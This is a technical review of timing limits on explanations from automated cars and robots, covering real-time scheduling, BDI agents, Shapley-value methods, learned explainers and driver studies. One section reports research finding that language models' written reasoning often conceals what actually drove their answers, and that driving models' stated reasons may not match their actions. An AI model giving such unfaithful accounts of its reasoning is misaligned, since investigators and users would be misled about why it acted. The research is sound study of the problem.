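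Adding processors does not guarantee that every task will meet its deadline. Suppose that one task needs a processor for its whole period, and that many tiny tasks have slightly earlier deadlines. If all the tasks share all the processors under EDF, the tiny ones run first on every processor and the long one starts too late, however many processors there are. The designer can avoid this by assigning each task permanently to one processor, where the simple test applies again. A carmaker could therefore add a separate processor for explanations, which would solve part of the scheduling problem but increase cost, weight and power consumption.

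A *Constant Bandwidth Server* handles irregular work by giving it a budget of Q milliseconds in every period of T milliseconds. The budget shrinks as the work runs. In the Linux version, work that has used up its budget waits until the server's current deadline, when it receives a new budget and a deadline one period later. The work can therefore never take more than Q/T of the processor, and the designer can add this share to the EDF test as if the server were one more periodic task. *Resource Reservation in Dynamic Real-Time Systems* (Abeni, 2004) presents the method as a way to run multimedia programs beside critical tasks, with each task held to its share whatever it requests. An explanation that takes longer than expected will therefore finish late without delaying the brakes.

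### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A car has one processor and the following tasks:

| Task | Computing time | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (steering and braking) | 20 ms | 50 ms | 0.4 |
| Perception (camera images) | 30 ms | 100 ms | 0.3 |
| Server for explanations | 40 ms | 200 ms | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 0.9 |

The total is below 1, so the car passes the test. Suppose it brakes at time zero, and an explanation for the driver needs 300 milliseconds of computing and is due one second later. All the tasks start together, the server has its full budget, and ties go to the driving tasks. Control has the nearest deadline and runs for the first 20 milliseconds. Perception runs until 50, control runs again until 70, and the explanation gets the 30 milliseconds that remain before the next image arrives. It gets 10 more between 170 and 180, which uses up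 the server's budget, so it waits until 200.

The server guarantees 40 milliseconds of computing in each period, or 200 milliseconds by the end of the first second. The explanation needs 300 milliseconds, which takes 300/40 = 7.5 periods, so it is guaranteed to finish only by the end of the eighth period, at 1.6 seconds. In this schedule it would finish at 1.49 seconds, which is also too late.

The designer can cut the explanation to 200 milliseconds of computing, which the server provides by the end of its fifth period, at one second. Or she can raise the server's budget to 60 milliseconds, a share of 0.3, so that five periods provide the full 300 milliseconds. The three shares then add up to 1, which leaves no computing time for route planning. If the worst case for perception is 31 milliseconds instead of 30, the total is 1.01 and the test fails.

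Both solutions also assume that the server's budget is full when the car brakes. If the larger server has just used its 60 milliseconds on an earlier question, it may have to wait another 140 milliseconds for a new budget, and the explanation is guaranteed only within 1.14 seconds. An explanation that passes the test on its own may therefore be late when two events happen close together, as they often do in an accident.

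The test also checks each task separately, whereas the deer example depends on a chain of tasks. If a deer appears just after the camera has taken an image, the next image comes 100 milliseconds later. Perception may then take its full 100 milliseconds and control another 50, so the deadlines alone guarantee a brake command only within 250 milliseconds, and the car has 210. A closer analysis of the schedule might give a better figure, but a cautious designer could instead process an image every 50 milliseconds, which would reduce the guaranteed time to 150. Perception would then take 30/50 = 0.6 of the processor and control the other 0.4, leaving no time for explanations, so on this hardware the designer could not both guarantee braking in this simple way and explain it on time.

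### How a BDI agent chooses and gives reasons

The example treats an explanation as 300 milliseconds of work but does not specify what that work is. BDI agents are attractive because they have already done much of it by the time they act. *RT-BDI* (Alzetta, Giorgini and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard cycle, in which the agent perceives an event and updates its beliefs. If a new belief satisfies the precondition of a desire, the desire becomes a goal. The agent looks up the plans for that goal, discards those whose preconditions fail, and selects one of the rest as its intention, which it then carries out.

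One example is a robot vacuum cleaner. Its plan for cleaning the bathroom may start only if the dust container is less than 80 per cent full and the battery is above 40 per cent. While the plan runs, the battery must stay above 20 per cent. If the owner finds the bathroom half clean, the program can look up which condition failed and report that the battery ran low. This explanation is faithful because the failed condition is what stopped the plan, so the program doesn't have to reconstruct a reason. The explanation doesn't include why the designer chose 20 per cent, which the owner might want to ask the manufacturer.

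*RT-BDI* adds scheduling to this cycle in two places. The agent uses EDF to decide which intention to work on, and it checks whether the processor has enough capacity for a plan before committing to it. In the vacuum cleaner example, looking for obstacles takes 0.2 of the processor's time and checking the battery takes 0.1. The tasks in the cleaning plan run one after another, so only the largest share counts, which is 0.4 for moving. The total is 0.7, so the processor can take on the plan.

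When several goals compete, the agent solves a *knapsack problem*, in which one packs the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. It maximises

Σᵢ prᵢ Σⱼ prefᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ,

where prᵢ is the priority of goal i, prefᵢⱼ is how much the agent prefers plan j for that goal, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if it chooses the plan and 0 if not. It may choose at most one plan per goal, and the chosen plans must fit into the unused share of the processor.

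One can treat an explanation as a goal in this formula, although the formula was not written for explanations. The detail of the explanation then depends on how much processing the car's other tasks need. Suppose that 0.3 of the processor is free. A new route has a priority of 0.9 and a single plan, which needs 0.1 of the processor and has a preference of 1. An explanation has a priority of 0.3 and two plans. The full version needs 0.3 of the processor and has a preference of 2, while the short version needs 0.2 and has a preference of 1. The full explanation alone scores 0.6. The new route and the short explanation together use exactly the free 0.3 and score 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, so the agent chooses them.

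The formula is flawed because it doesn't always produce the stated behaviour, in which the agent drops lower-priority goals when it cannot pursue them all. Suppose one goal has priority 0.9 and needs the whole free share of 0.3, while two others have priority 0.5 and need 0.15 each, with all preferences equal to 1. The two lesser goals together score 1.0, against 0.9 for the urgent one, so the agent drops the urgent goal. In a car, the lesser goals might be two explanations and the urgent one an emergency manoeuvre. A designer would have to keep safety tasks out of this competition. But then explanations would be dropped first when the processor is overloaded, which is most likely in an emergency, when people most want to know the agent's reasons.

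Alzetta and colleagues work through the vacuum cleaner example on paper, setting task times by judging how complex each action is. They leave the agent's own reasoning out of the schedule to keep the example simple, although they say it should count as a task. In a car, the brakes could come on too late if the agent takes too long to choose a plan.

### The 2020 architecture and road map

The paper that contains the claim about accountability appeared the same year and discusses how to add explanations to such an agent. In a *layered* architecture, fast control and slower reasoning run in separate layers that depend on each other. This is easier to design, but the reasoning layer has no guaranteed timing, so Alzetta and colleagues conclude that the whole system cannot be guaranteed to meet hard deadlines.

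An *integrated* architecture combines reasoning with real-time responses in one of two ways. Designers can add real-time reflexes to a reasoning system, so that an emergency cuts the reasoning short, or they can put the reasoning into a real-time system, where it has to meet deadlines like any other task. Alzetta and colleagues prefer the second approach and would put the explanations there too, so that the agent can always give a basic reason and adjust the detail to the time and resources available.

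A slow reasoning layer cannot explain a swerve in time for a driver to approve it. For most other purposes, a car with both a fast layer and a slow one may be good enough. The fast layer could brake under a simple rule about obstacles and stopping distances and record that the rule fired, which provides a basic reason for the braking. The passenger's explanation has a soft deadline, so the slow layer could give a fuller account a few seconds later.

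The proposal also doesn't specify how to shorten an explanation. *RT-BDI* mentions an earlier agent design in which one component produces a minimally acceptable answer and a second improves it if time permits. In the worked example, the car might use its first 40 milliseconds of computing to produce "animal in lane", which would be ready by 0.2 seconds, and later budgets to add the distance, the missing shoulder and the alternatives it rejected. Every version would be true, and the driver would get more detail if there was time. But Alzetta and colleagues also allow an agent to save time by lowering an explanation's "quality". If that includes faithfulness, the car could meet its deadline by giving a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. A false explanation delivered on time is worse for accountability than none, since an investigator may believe it.

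They also acknowledge, but do not solve, the problem of what to do when an explanation is not ready by a critical deadline. A tight real-time schedule leaves little room for a second attempt. In the worked example, the explanation has received 200 of its 300 milliseconds when the deadline passes. If the car abandons it, that work is wasted. If the car continues and has to brake again at that moment, the second explanation has to wait for the first to finish. The two need 600 milliseconds in total, or 15 periods of the server, so the second is guaranteed to be ready only three seconds after the start, one second after its own deadline. If the explanation is needed for a driver's approval, the car should drop it once it is late and fall back on a safe action that needs no approval. If it is needed for an inquiry, the car should save the unfinished work with a note of the time.

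The road map divides the remaining work into four phases. The first adds priorities, deadlines and worst-case execution times to the BDI model. It would also determine what kind of task an explanation is, because periodic and aperiodic tasks need different treatment.

The second phase deals with failed plans, including failed explanations. An explanation may fail because time ran out. It may also fail because the two sides lack common terms or because the agent misjudges what the listener already knows, and more computing time would not fix either of these problems.

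The third phase concerns communication between agents. The usual messaging standard cannot bound delivery times or handle an explanation that takes several exchanges. Alzetta and colleagues suggest replacing it with a messaging technology from aerospace. Here the road map relies on work by Calvaresi, who with several co-authors published a mathematical model of real-time multi-agent systems in 2021. They trace the poor timing of existing systems to three components: the scheduler inside each agent, the software that carries messages, and the protocols by which agents negotiate. In a simulator, they compared how often agents missed deadlines under the scheduling methods of popular platforms and under their own. Message timing matters when an explanation involves several machines. If a car stopped because a junction controller told it to, the car needs the controller's reasons before it can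 explain the stop, so a late message delays the explanation even if the car's scheduler works perfectly.

The fourth phase is a prototype, tested in simulation or on real devices. Its builders would have to start almost from scratch, because Alzetta and colleagues consider the established agent platforms unsuitable. These platforms run on Java, which the researchers say cannot guarantee timing, and schedule tasks by methods such as first come, first served.

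### A real-time BDI agent in a game

*Real-Time BDI Agents* (Traldi, Bruschetti and colleagues, 2022) developed many of the mechanisms used in these phases. Giorgini, who worked on both 2020 papers, also worked on this one. The 2022 paper corrects a weakness of *RT-BDI*, which gave deadlines to tasks but not to goals. A car built on the earlier model could run every steering computation on time but had no way to represent that it should leave the motorway by the next exit.

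The agent has three layers. The top layer holds its beliefs, desires and plans. Each desire has a precondition, a description of what the agent should achieve, a deadline and a priority. The middle layer checks whether a plan's preconditions hold and whether the processor has enough capacity to run it, then monitors its progress. The bottom layer runs the resulting small tasks under a scheduling rule such as earliest deadline first (EDF).

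At the start of each round, the agent activates the desires whose preconditions hold. For each new goal, it searches its library for a plan that suits the current situation and finishes by the goal's deadline. If it finds none, it calls a separate planning program to work out a timed sequence of actions, which it saves for future use. It then carries out the next step of its plans and reads its sensors. Every action has an expected duration, a condition that must hold throughout, and an expected result. If the condition fails or the result doesn't appear, the agent stops the plan and looks for another.

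Traldi and colleagues tested the design in a video game in which robots collect resources on a grid and take them to a warehouse. A human player can interfere, for instance by moving a robot. In one run, a robot called C1 is fetching two resources alone when the player adds a second robot, C2, at time 15. The agent detects the change at time 20, when C1 has completed its current step. Because the old plan was made for a single robot, the agent replaces it with one that uses both.

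In another run, the planning program finds a way for two robots to finish their work in 600 time units, with every action on time. The middle layer rejects the plan at the scheduling check because the robots' simultaneous actions at the fourth step need more computing capacity than the agent has. The planner had treated each robot as always able to perform one action, whatever the other was doing. Similarly, a planner that doesn't account for the computing capacity an explanation needs could schedule one when the car's computing load is highest, and the conflict would emerge only afterwards.

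These runs show that the parts work together, but they provide little evidence about speed. Traldi and colleagues aimed in part to examine the efficiency of the reasoning cycle, but for this they present a step-by-step log in abstract time units, without a comparison with another agent. Their claim to enforce deadlines "at all levels" is also hard to reconcile with the limits they admit. The schedule ignores the time the agent spends searching for a plan and running its own cycle, and the agent responds to outside events only after finishing the tasks it has already scheduled. They attribute the second limit to the simulator. A player can wait five time units for a robot to notice a newcomer, but a car that finished its current task before noticing the deer might have used up its 0.21 seconds.

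The agent never tells the player why it changed its plan. None of the tasks in the game is an explanation, and no goal requires one. The project therefore lacks the explanation part of every phase in the road map. It otherwise achieves most of the first phase and part of the second, since the agent can replace a failed plan. It does little for the third, because the robots cannot communicate with one another and receive their goals from a coordinator. It provides the prototype for the fourth, but only in simulation.

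One could probably add explanations without changing the design. "The passenger knows why the car braked" could be a goal with a three-second deadline and a low priority, and "explain the braking" could be an action with an expected duration. The agent would then check whether it had time to explain, just as it checks whether it has time to move a robot. But it would need a reliable estimate of that duration, and the game does not show how to get one.

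The log is more immediately useful for accountability. It records the time of each round, the sensor readings, the active goals and the plan the agent chose. The published excerpt shows that C2 arrived at time 15 and that a new plan replaced the old one at time 20, but it doesn't state that the old plan failed because the number of robots had changed. Readers have to work this out or rely on the paper's commentary. An investigator would want the log to include the failed condition too, and storing it would take very little time because the agent has just evaluated it.

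### Explanations prepared in advance

A designer can also do much of the computing before the car is sold instead of at the critical moment. In *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, Schwammberger and Klös (2022) propose deriving explanations from the formal models that engineers already use to check a system's safety. Their example is a *timed automaton*, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks that determine when the system may or must move from one state to another.

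The automaton controls a car at a junction. It has four states: far from a junction, approaching one, about to turn, and on the junction. As the car approaches, it broadcasts a priority, which rises as it waits. The car goes ahead only if its priority is the highest, its path is free and a set waiting time has passed. When it is about to turn, it gives way only to a vehicle with a much higher priority, such as an ambulance.

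Each transition has conditions and leads to actions, so one can search backwards from an action to find all its possible causes. Schwammberger and Klös collect these causes in a tree and trim it for its audience. A passenger's tree keeps only the reasons for starting and for abandoning a turn, while an engineer might also want the internal counters. Someone then rewrites the conditions in plain language, so the one about a much higher priority becomes a statement about emergency vehicles and their right of way. When the car abandons a turn, the software compares its records with the tree to find the branch that applies.

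A small, fixed tree should make the worst-case execution time easy to find, because the software can follow only a limited number of branches. If the search took at most 40 milliseconds, the server in the worked example would deliver the result by 0.2 seconds. Schwammberger and Klös have not implemented the method, so there are no timings to support this. They mention speed only briefly, as a reason to remove irrelevant details when an explanation is urgent.

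The automaton has clocks, so timing can be part of the reason for an action. For example, the car can report that it started to turn because the waiting time had passed. An explanation that gave only the order of events would leave this out.

The explanation depends on the model, which Schwammberger and Klös assume covers everything the system can do and represents it correctly. An incomplete model will leave some actions unexplained, and a wrong one will probably produce wrong explanations, though they point out that a wrong explanation can help engineers find the error. Even if the model is correct, the real car may behave differently because of a worn sensor or a programming mistake, and crashes often involve such faults. An investigator should therefore check the tree's explanation against the recorded sensor data before relying on it.

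### Learned agents

All these designs are easiest to apply to software whose steps people have written down. Alzetta and colleagues go further and argue that symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit concepts and rules, is mandatory in safety-critical systems. They would allow machine learning only for particular sub-problems, because its uncertainty could lead to catastrophe. A designer who accepts this can still use a neural network to detect the deer and a BDI agent to decide whether to brake.

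Even so, the agent's explanation doesn't cover how the network produced the belief the agent acted on. The agent can report that it braked because it believed an animal was in the lane. If the network mistook a shadow for a deer, that report describes the agent's reasoning accurately but doesn't explain the mistake. Explaining the network's output requires a separate method, and some of these methods run the network repeatedly on altered images. If one run takes 30 milliseconds and the method needs 500 runs, the explanation takes 15 seconds of computing time. The server in the worked example would need 375 periods, or 75 seconds, to finish it.

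The running time of a learned component is not always harder to limit than that of a symbolic one. A network of fixed size performs the same calculations for every image of the same size, so its running time may be fairly steady on dedicated hardware. A symbolic planner may find a plan at once or search for a very long time, and Traldi and colleagues left this search time out of their schedule. Time limits are harder to guarantee for learned systems whose workload varies with the situation, such as language models, which take longer to write longer answers. A designer can limit the answer's length, but then has to make sure that the important reason comes before the cutoff.

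The Constant Bandwidth Server still protects the brakes in such cases, because it limits the explanation's share of processor time without knowing how long the work will take. However, it cannot guarantee when the work will finish. If an explanation usually needs 150 milliseconds of computing but occasionally 500, a server with a share of 0.2 delivers the usual one within 0.8 seconds and the long one within 2.6. With a deadline of one second, the designer can only estimate how often the explanation is likely to be on time, and the estimate holds only if the test drives resembled the roads where the car will be used. Abeni plans for multimedia in a similar way, using average demands for video and worst cases for critical tasks. A passenger can tolerate a late explanation, like a late video frame, but a driver who has to approve a swerve cannot, so a car with such an explainer should not ask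 for the driver's approval.

Schwammberger and Klös note that when a system changes through learning or a software update, its explanation model has to change too, but they leave the methods for this to future work. Until the explanation model is updated, a car that has changed after sale might give outdated reasons for its new behaviour. It would also need new timing measurements if the update changed how long its computations take.

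A designer can still guarantee that a car with a learned component saves the record an investigator needs to rerun the network later. The record consists of an image, a command and a version number. Its size is known, so the designer can bound the time needed to save it much more easily than the time needed to produce an explanation. If saving took 2 milliseconds per image, it would add 0.02 to the total share in the worked example.

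## Computational measurements: how long an explanation takes to produce

The worked example allowed 300 milliseconds of computing for an explanation, but that figure was invented. Published times range from less than a millisecond to 22 minutes. The long times usually come from methods that rerun a neural network many times on altered inputs to find which inputs affect the result.

*XAI-on-RAN* (2025), a paper on AI in mobile phone networks, breaks the delay down as T_inf + T_xai + T_comm, the times for running the model, explaining its output and passing messages. If an explanation method needs m further runs of the model, one after another, T_xai is m × T_inf. Suppose the car's network takes 30 milliseconds per image, and the explanation has to be ready within the 210 milliseconds the car has before it must brake. The decision leaves 180 milliseconds, enough for six more runs if nothing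 else needs the processor.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Shapley values are a popular way to explain a single prediction. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its players. In an explanation, the players are the model's inputs, called *features*, and the winnings are its output. Let v(S) be the output when the model knows only the features in the set S. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

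φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. In other words, one averages how much i adds to the sets of each size, and then averages over the sizes.

Suppose a network estimates how likely it is that the car must brake. It uses three features: an animal shape in the camera image, a radar echo and a wet road. The outputs below are invented.

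| Features the network knows | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Camera | 50% |
| Radar | 30% |
| Wet road | 10% |
| Camera and radar | 90% |
| Camera and wet road | 56% |
| Radar and wet road | 30% |
| All three | 96% |

The camera adds 40 points on its own. It adds 60 points when added to the radar and 46 when added to the wet road, an average of 53, and 66 when added to both together. The camera's Shapley value is the average of 40, 53 and 66, which is 53. The same steps give 30 for the radar and 3 for the wet road. The three values add up to 86, the difference between the output with all the features and the output with none.

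This took eight outputs, because each feature is either in or out, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 sets. At 30 milliseconds each, the outputs take 0.24 seconds, so even three features are too many for the car's 0.21 seconds. In general, n features have 2ⁿ sets. Twenty features need 1,048,576 outputs, which would take the same network 8.7 hours, and every further feature doubles the time.

Each output may take more than one run of the network, because most networks need a value for every input. The software has to supply any missing values, often by averaging the network's output over many typical ones. The method used to fill in missing values also affects the result, and *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes a continuing debate about which to use.

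### Estimating from a sample

KernelSHAP, a widely used method, estimates Shapley values from a random sample of feature subsets. It fits one score per feature so that the scores in each subset add up as closely as possible to the change in the model's output. The estimate approaches the exact values slowly as the sample grows, because halving the random error typically takes four times as many samples.

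Jethani and colleagues timed KernelSHAP on 1,000 small photographs, each divided into 196 squares. KernelSHAP took 454 minutes, or 27 seconds per image, on eight cores of an Intel Xeon Gold 6148 processor and one Nvidia V100 graphics card. On another set of photographs, it took 65 seconds per image.

More recent work also reports long times. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) reports 53.7 seconds per prediction for KernelSHAP on tabular data and 14.6 seconds for LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's outputs near the case in question. In *Rule of Thumb* (2026), a Shapley explanation of a language model's prediction about a court case took an average of 1,320 seconds, or 22 minutes.

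Some methods avoid the repeated runs. Grad-CAM, for example, uses signals inside the network to make a heat map of the influential parts of an image. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) reports 0.12 seconds for Grad-CAM on remote-sensing images, against 28.63 seconds for LIME. Taking fewer samples speeds LIME up but makes its results less reliable.

### Training a second model to explain

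FastSHAP does most of its computation in advance, by training a second network, the explainer, to output Shapley values in a single run. During training, the explainer outputs a value for each feature, and the software checks whether the values for a random subset of features add up to that subset's effect on the output. Suppose the explainer gives 50 for the camera and 35 for the radar, which add up to 85. In the example above, the camera and radar together raise the output by only 80, so the squared error is 25. Training reduces the average of such errors over many subsets, so the software never has to calculate exact Shapley values for the explainer to copy.

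The following results are for the photographs that took KernelSHAP 27 seconds each. Jethani and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing the regions that each method ranked as important and measuring how well a classifier still agreed with the original decision. A low score is good, because removing important regions should change the decision. They also tested keeping only the important regions, where a high score is good.

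| Method | Time per image | Important regions removed (lower is better) | Only important regions kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 2.4 ms | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 23 ms | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| KernelSHAP | 27 s | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| KernelSHAP with trained filling | 28 s | 0.54 | 0.86 |

FastSHAP was about ten thousand times faster than KernelSHAP and no worse on either test. However, KernelSHAP with a better way of filling in missing regions (last row) was clearly more accurate than FastSHAP when only the important regions remained. A trained explainer also cannot use extra time to improve its accuracy. On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs of the model to get as close to the exact values as FastSHAP did in one, and the best sampling method needed 200 to 500. With more runs than that, sampling is more accurate.

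Training took 694 minutes on these photographs, as long as KernelSHAP needs for about 1,500 explanations. A car that explained ten images a second would reach that number within three minutes. Unusual scenes are a greater worry than training time, because an explainer is probably least reliable on images unlike those it was trained on, and accidents often involve such scenes. Later work has extended the idea to other kinds of model, including networks whose inputs are whole functions instead of lists of numbers (*OperatorSHAP*, 2026).

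The most relevant measurement for cars comes from *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026), in which Ye, Lv and colleagues trained a driving planner with six rules: avoid collisions, stay in the lane, obey the speed limit, respect the car's physical limits, drive smoothly and make progress. Their exact explanation is a calculation of how strongly each rule would push the planned path in a different direction. A small additional network, the *head*, learns to estimate these strengths from the planner's internal state.

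On an Nvidia RTX 4080 card, planning took 251 milliseconds per step without the head and 246 with it, so the head caused no measurable delay. Planning with the exact calculation took 465 milliseconds. But the head agreed with the exact calculation on the dominant rule in only about 71 per cent of cases. If the car swerved mainly to avoid a collision, the head's explanation might be that it was trying to stay in its lane. The exact calculation is better for an inquiry. It took only 63 milliseconds on stored planner states, so an investigator could run it later if the car had saved those states.

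Even the exact version does not show that a rule produced the path, because the rules shape the planner during training but the planner does not use them while driving. A high collision pressure shows only that the collision rule would change the path. Ye and colleagues found that higher pressures tended to precede higher risks of the same kind in simulation, but the correlation was weak, at around 0.2. They leave tests that intervene in the planner to future work.

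*KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a system that detects money laundering and has 200 milliseconds to make and explain each decision. The system also uses a learned explainer, and the paper argues that anyone who uses one must publish the gap between the explanation and the model instead of assuming that it is small. The paper also discloses that one of its own measures of that gap turned out to measure nothing. Few systems are documented this frankly, and without such an account a regulator cannot tell how much accuracy the manufacturer gave up for speed.

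### Stopping early

An *anytime* method produces a rough answer early and improves it until time runs out. Sampling works this way to some extent, since one can stop after any number of subsets and use the current estimate. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) takes a more logic-based approach, searching for minimal sets of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. A feature's score is the proportion of these sets that contain it.

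Suppose a decision to brake has four such sets: camera and radar, camera and speed, camera and map, and radar and speed. The camera is in three of them and scores 0.75, the radar and the speed score 0.5 each, and the map scores 0.25. If the software must stop after finding the first two, it scores the camera 1 and the map 0. These scores are wrong, but each set it found is still a correct reason for the decision. The passenger can be told truthfully that the camera and radar together were enough to make the car brake.

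In *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023), the search repeats for as long as resources last. Each round finds either a new set of features that guarantees the decision or a set that could overturn it if those features changed. In the earlier paper's tests on images of 28 by 28 pixels, the method's scores after ten seconds were closer to its own two-hour result than the scores from LIME and SHAP, which took less than a second per image. The comparison favours the new method because LIME and SHAP estimate a different quantity from the two-hour result.

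Ten seconds is too long for a driver who has to approve a swerve. An anytime method of this kind also may not produce even its first answer by a deadline. To confirm that a set guarantees the decision, the software must rule out every possible counterexample, which can take a very long time for a large network.

### Models that are readable by design

A *linear model* multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) gives each feature's Shapley value as wᵢxᵢ, the weight times the feature, if a missing feature counts as zero. With 20 features, that takes 20 multiplications instead of a million runs, and the software has already done those multiplications to make the prediction. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explores a similar shortcut for additive models, a wider family that adds up separate contributions from features or small groups of them.

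A single decision tree is also readable, but many systems combine a large number of trees, which nobody can follow at once. TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to calculate Shapley values without going through every subset of features. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) timed TreeSHAP on software that detects attacks on internet-connected devices. Of two tree-based models with similar accuracy, XGBoost took 0.27 milliseconds to classify one observation and 3.3 milliseconds to explain it, while a random forest took 14 and 126 milliseconds. A designer who compares only accuracy could easily choose the random forest, whose explanations took 38 times as long.

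Tolay also made small changes to the inputs that kept the classification the same and barely changed the model's confidence. Typically, one of XGBoost's five most important features dropped out of the top five. An investigator who reran such an explanation with a slightly different sensor reading might therefore name a different cause.

Eisenberg and colleagues built a readable model for tables of data. A large pretrained model finds training examples similar to the new case, and the software uses them to fit a linear formula. The formula makes the prediction, so its terms are the explanation. Prediction and explanation together took 27 milliseconds, and the readable model was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the large pretrained one.

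To test faithfulness, Eisenberg and colleagues removed features in order of their supposed importance and measured how consistently the predicted probability fell. The readable model scored 0.470, LIME 0.449 and KernelSHAP 0.384, so the slower methods were no more faithful on this test. The test is a weak guide, because a simplified version of the readable model scored higher than the full one despite being less accurate (76 per cent against 90).

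The formula also omits how the features influenced the large model's choice of similar examples. It shows only how the prediction follows from the features, so a feature with a weight of zero may still have affected the result. A faster variant, which blends formulas fitted in advance, produced explanations almost at once, but for 44 per cent of the real cases every weight was zero and the explanation was empty.

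### Agents that write out their reasoning

Some robots and cars use language models that write down their reasoning before the robot or car acts. The explanation then exists before the action, but writing it is slow. *DynaHMRC* (2026) measured a small language model that plans for a team of robots. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer often used in robots, a plan took 12.4 seconds on average, at 27 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. Sending a message from one robot to another took about a millisecond. At that writing speed, the computer could produce five tokens in 0.21 seconds, barely enough for "animal in lane".

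Developers of driving models have had the same difficulty. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a model that writes down the causes of a manoeuvre, then generates a path with a component designed to meet real-time requirements. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) changes the design to a single reasoning step to remove its main bottleneck. Making the model write less can also save time, but the text may then leave out a reason.

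A robot can also use a language model only to describe what it is doing. In *Trust Through Transparency*, Sotomi, Kodi and Arab (2025) fitted a small delivery robot with a Raspberry Pi 4 computer and a connection to a remote language model. In 88 measurements, explanations took 6 to 51 seconds and averaged about 20. The test runs lasted only 22 to 25 seconds, so the robot could be near the end of its journey before it explained a turn at the start.

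The explanation's content is a bigger problem than the delay. The published prompt gives the language model a caption of the camera image and a summary of a heat map, but not the planned route. The instruction is to produce "a random suitable rerouting phrase". If the robot announces that it will go left around a group of people, the statement may therefore be unrelated to the navigation software's decision.

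Reasoning text is more likely to be faithful when the model that writes it also makes the decision, but this is not guaranteed. Researchers often test faithfulness by asking questions that include a misleading hint. When the model gives the answer the hint suggests, they check whether the text reveals the hint's influence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 such cases from 12 openly available models. The models' working text and the answer they showed the user diverged in 55.4 per cent of cases. The rate ranged from 19.6 to 94.7 per cent across models, so one model's rate is a poor guide to another's.

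These rates depend heavily on what counts as faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses a strict standard that requires the text to show that the model relied on the hint, not just mention it. The three other language models that acted as judges saw at most the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning, so they could have missed a later admission. By contrast, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, based on tests with small and medium-sized models, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An omission may therefore be harmless if the reasoning that does appear led to the answer.

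*Thought Branches* (2025) uses a more direct test, restarting the model from different points in its reasoning to see where the hint changes the distribution of answers. This can reveal a slight bias that builds up over many sentences without appearing in any one of them. But the test takes many runs, so checking written reasoning uses up the computing time it seemed to save.

All four of these works use written questions, and a car's reasoning may be more or less faithful than reasoning about those questions. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) sets out tests for driving. One changes the stated reasoning and measures whether the path also changes. Another removes from the image an object that the reasoning mentions. If a car's stated reason for braking is a deer, but it brakes the same way after the deer is removed,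 the deer was probably not the reason.

Training can make the problem worse. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) examines a driving model trained further with rewards for good driving, and finds a tension between its driving performance and the quality of its reasoning. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) tries to build faithfulness into the training examples. A rule-based planner produces a path and a record of the constraints and safety checks behind it, and software turns that record into the text the model learns to write. The examples are faithful because the text comes from the process that chose the path. However, the trained model generates its own text and path, and faithful examples do not guarantee that, on a new road, the text will reflect how the model chose the path.

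### Comparing running times with deadlines

Most published times are averages, but meeting a hard deadline depends on the worst case. Averages over large batches can also understate the time needed for a single explanation. Tolay measured 3.3 milliseconds to explain one XGBoost classification, but 0.29 milliseconds each when the software explained 5,000 together. A car has to explain one decision at a time, so it may need longer than FastSHAP's 2.4 milliseconds, an average over 1,000 images, even on the same hardware.

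The evidence for small devices is weaker than some of the claims suggest. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026) reports that its heat maps add between 0.005 and 0.125 milliseconds to a run of about 45 milliseconds. But that run already includes a basic heat map, and the times do not come from the chip the method is intended for. DAIS's *Real-Time Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of defence research, claims live explanations of video and audio on a small processor near the sensors, but gives no running time.

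The differences between methods are large enough to be useful, even with generous allowances for all this. Trained explainers and readable models can probably produce an explanation before a driver has to approve a manoeuvre, provided the decision itself is fast enough. Sampling is too slow for this with the networks and hardware tested here. An investigator with the stored inputs and a copy of the network can wait 27 seconds or even 22 minutes, and so can choose the most accurate method available.

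All these measurements stop when the software finishes. The head in Ye and colleagues' planner produces its six numbers in about 8 milliseconds, but that figure doesn't measure whether a driver understood them or whether anyone at the manufacturer later answered for the result.

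## Experiments with people: when an explanation can be used

People can use an explanation only once they have noticed and understood it, which takes much longer than the few milliseconds some software needs to produce one. Researchers have studied the effects of timing in driving simulators, on real roads, in computer games and in online surveys. They measured trust, mental workload and comprehension, often by asking participants to rate themselves. None of the studies tested whether anyone had to answer for what a machine did, so their results are relevant to accountability only where it depends on somebody understanding a reason in time, as when a driver has to approve a swerve.

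### Before or after the manoeuvre

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019), a University of Michigan study, compared explanations given before a car acted with those given afterwards. The 32 participants sat in a real car facing a projected road while software did all the driving. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, and on every drive the car made three unexpected but reasonable manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or pulling over for a police car.

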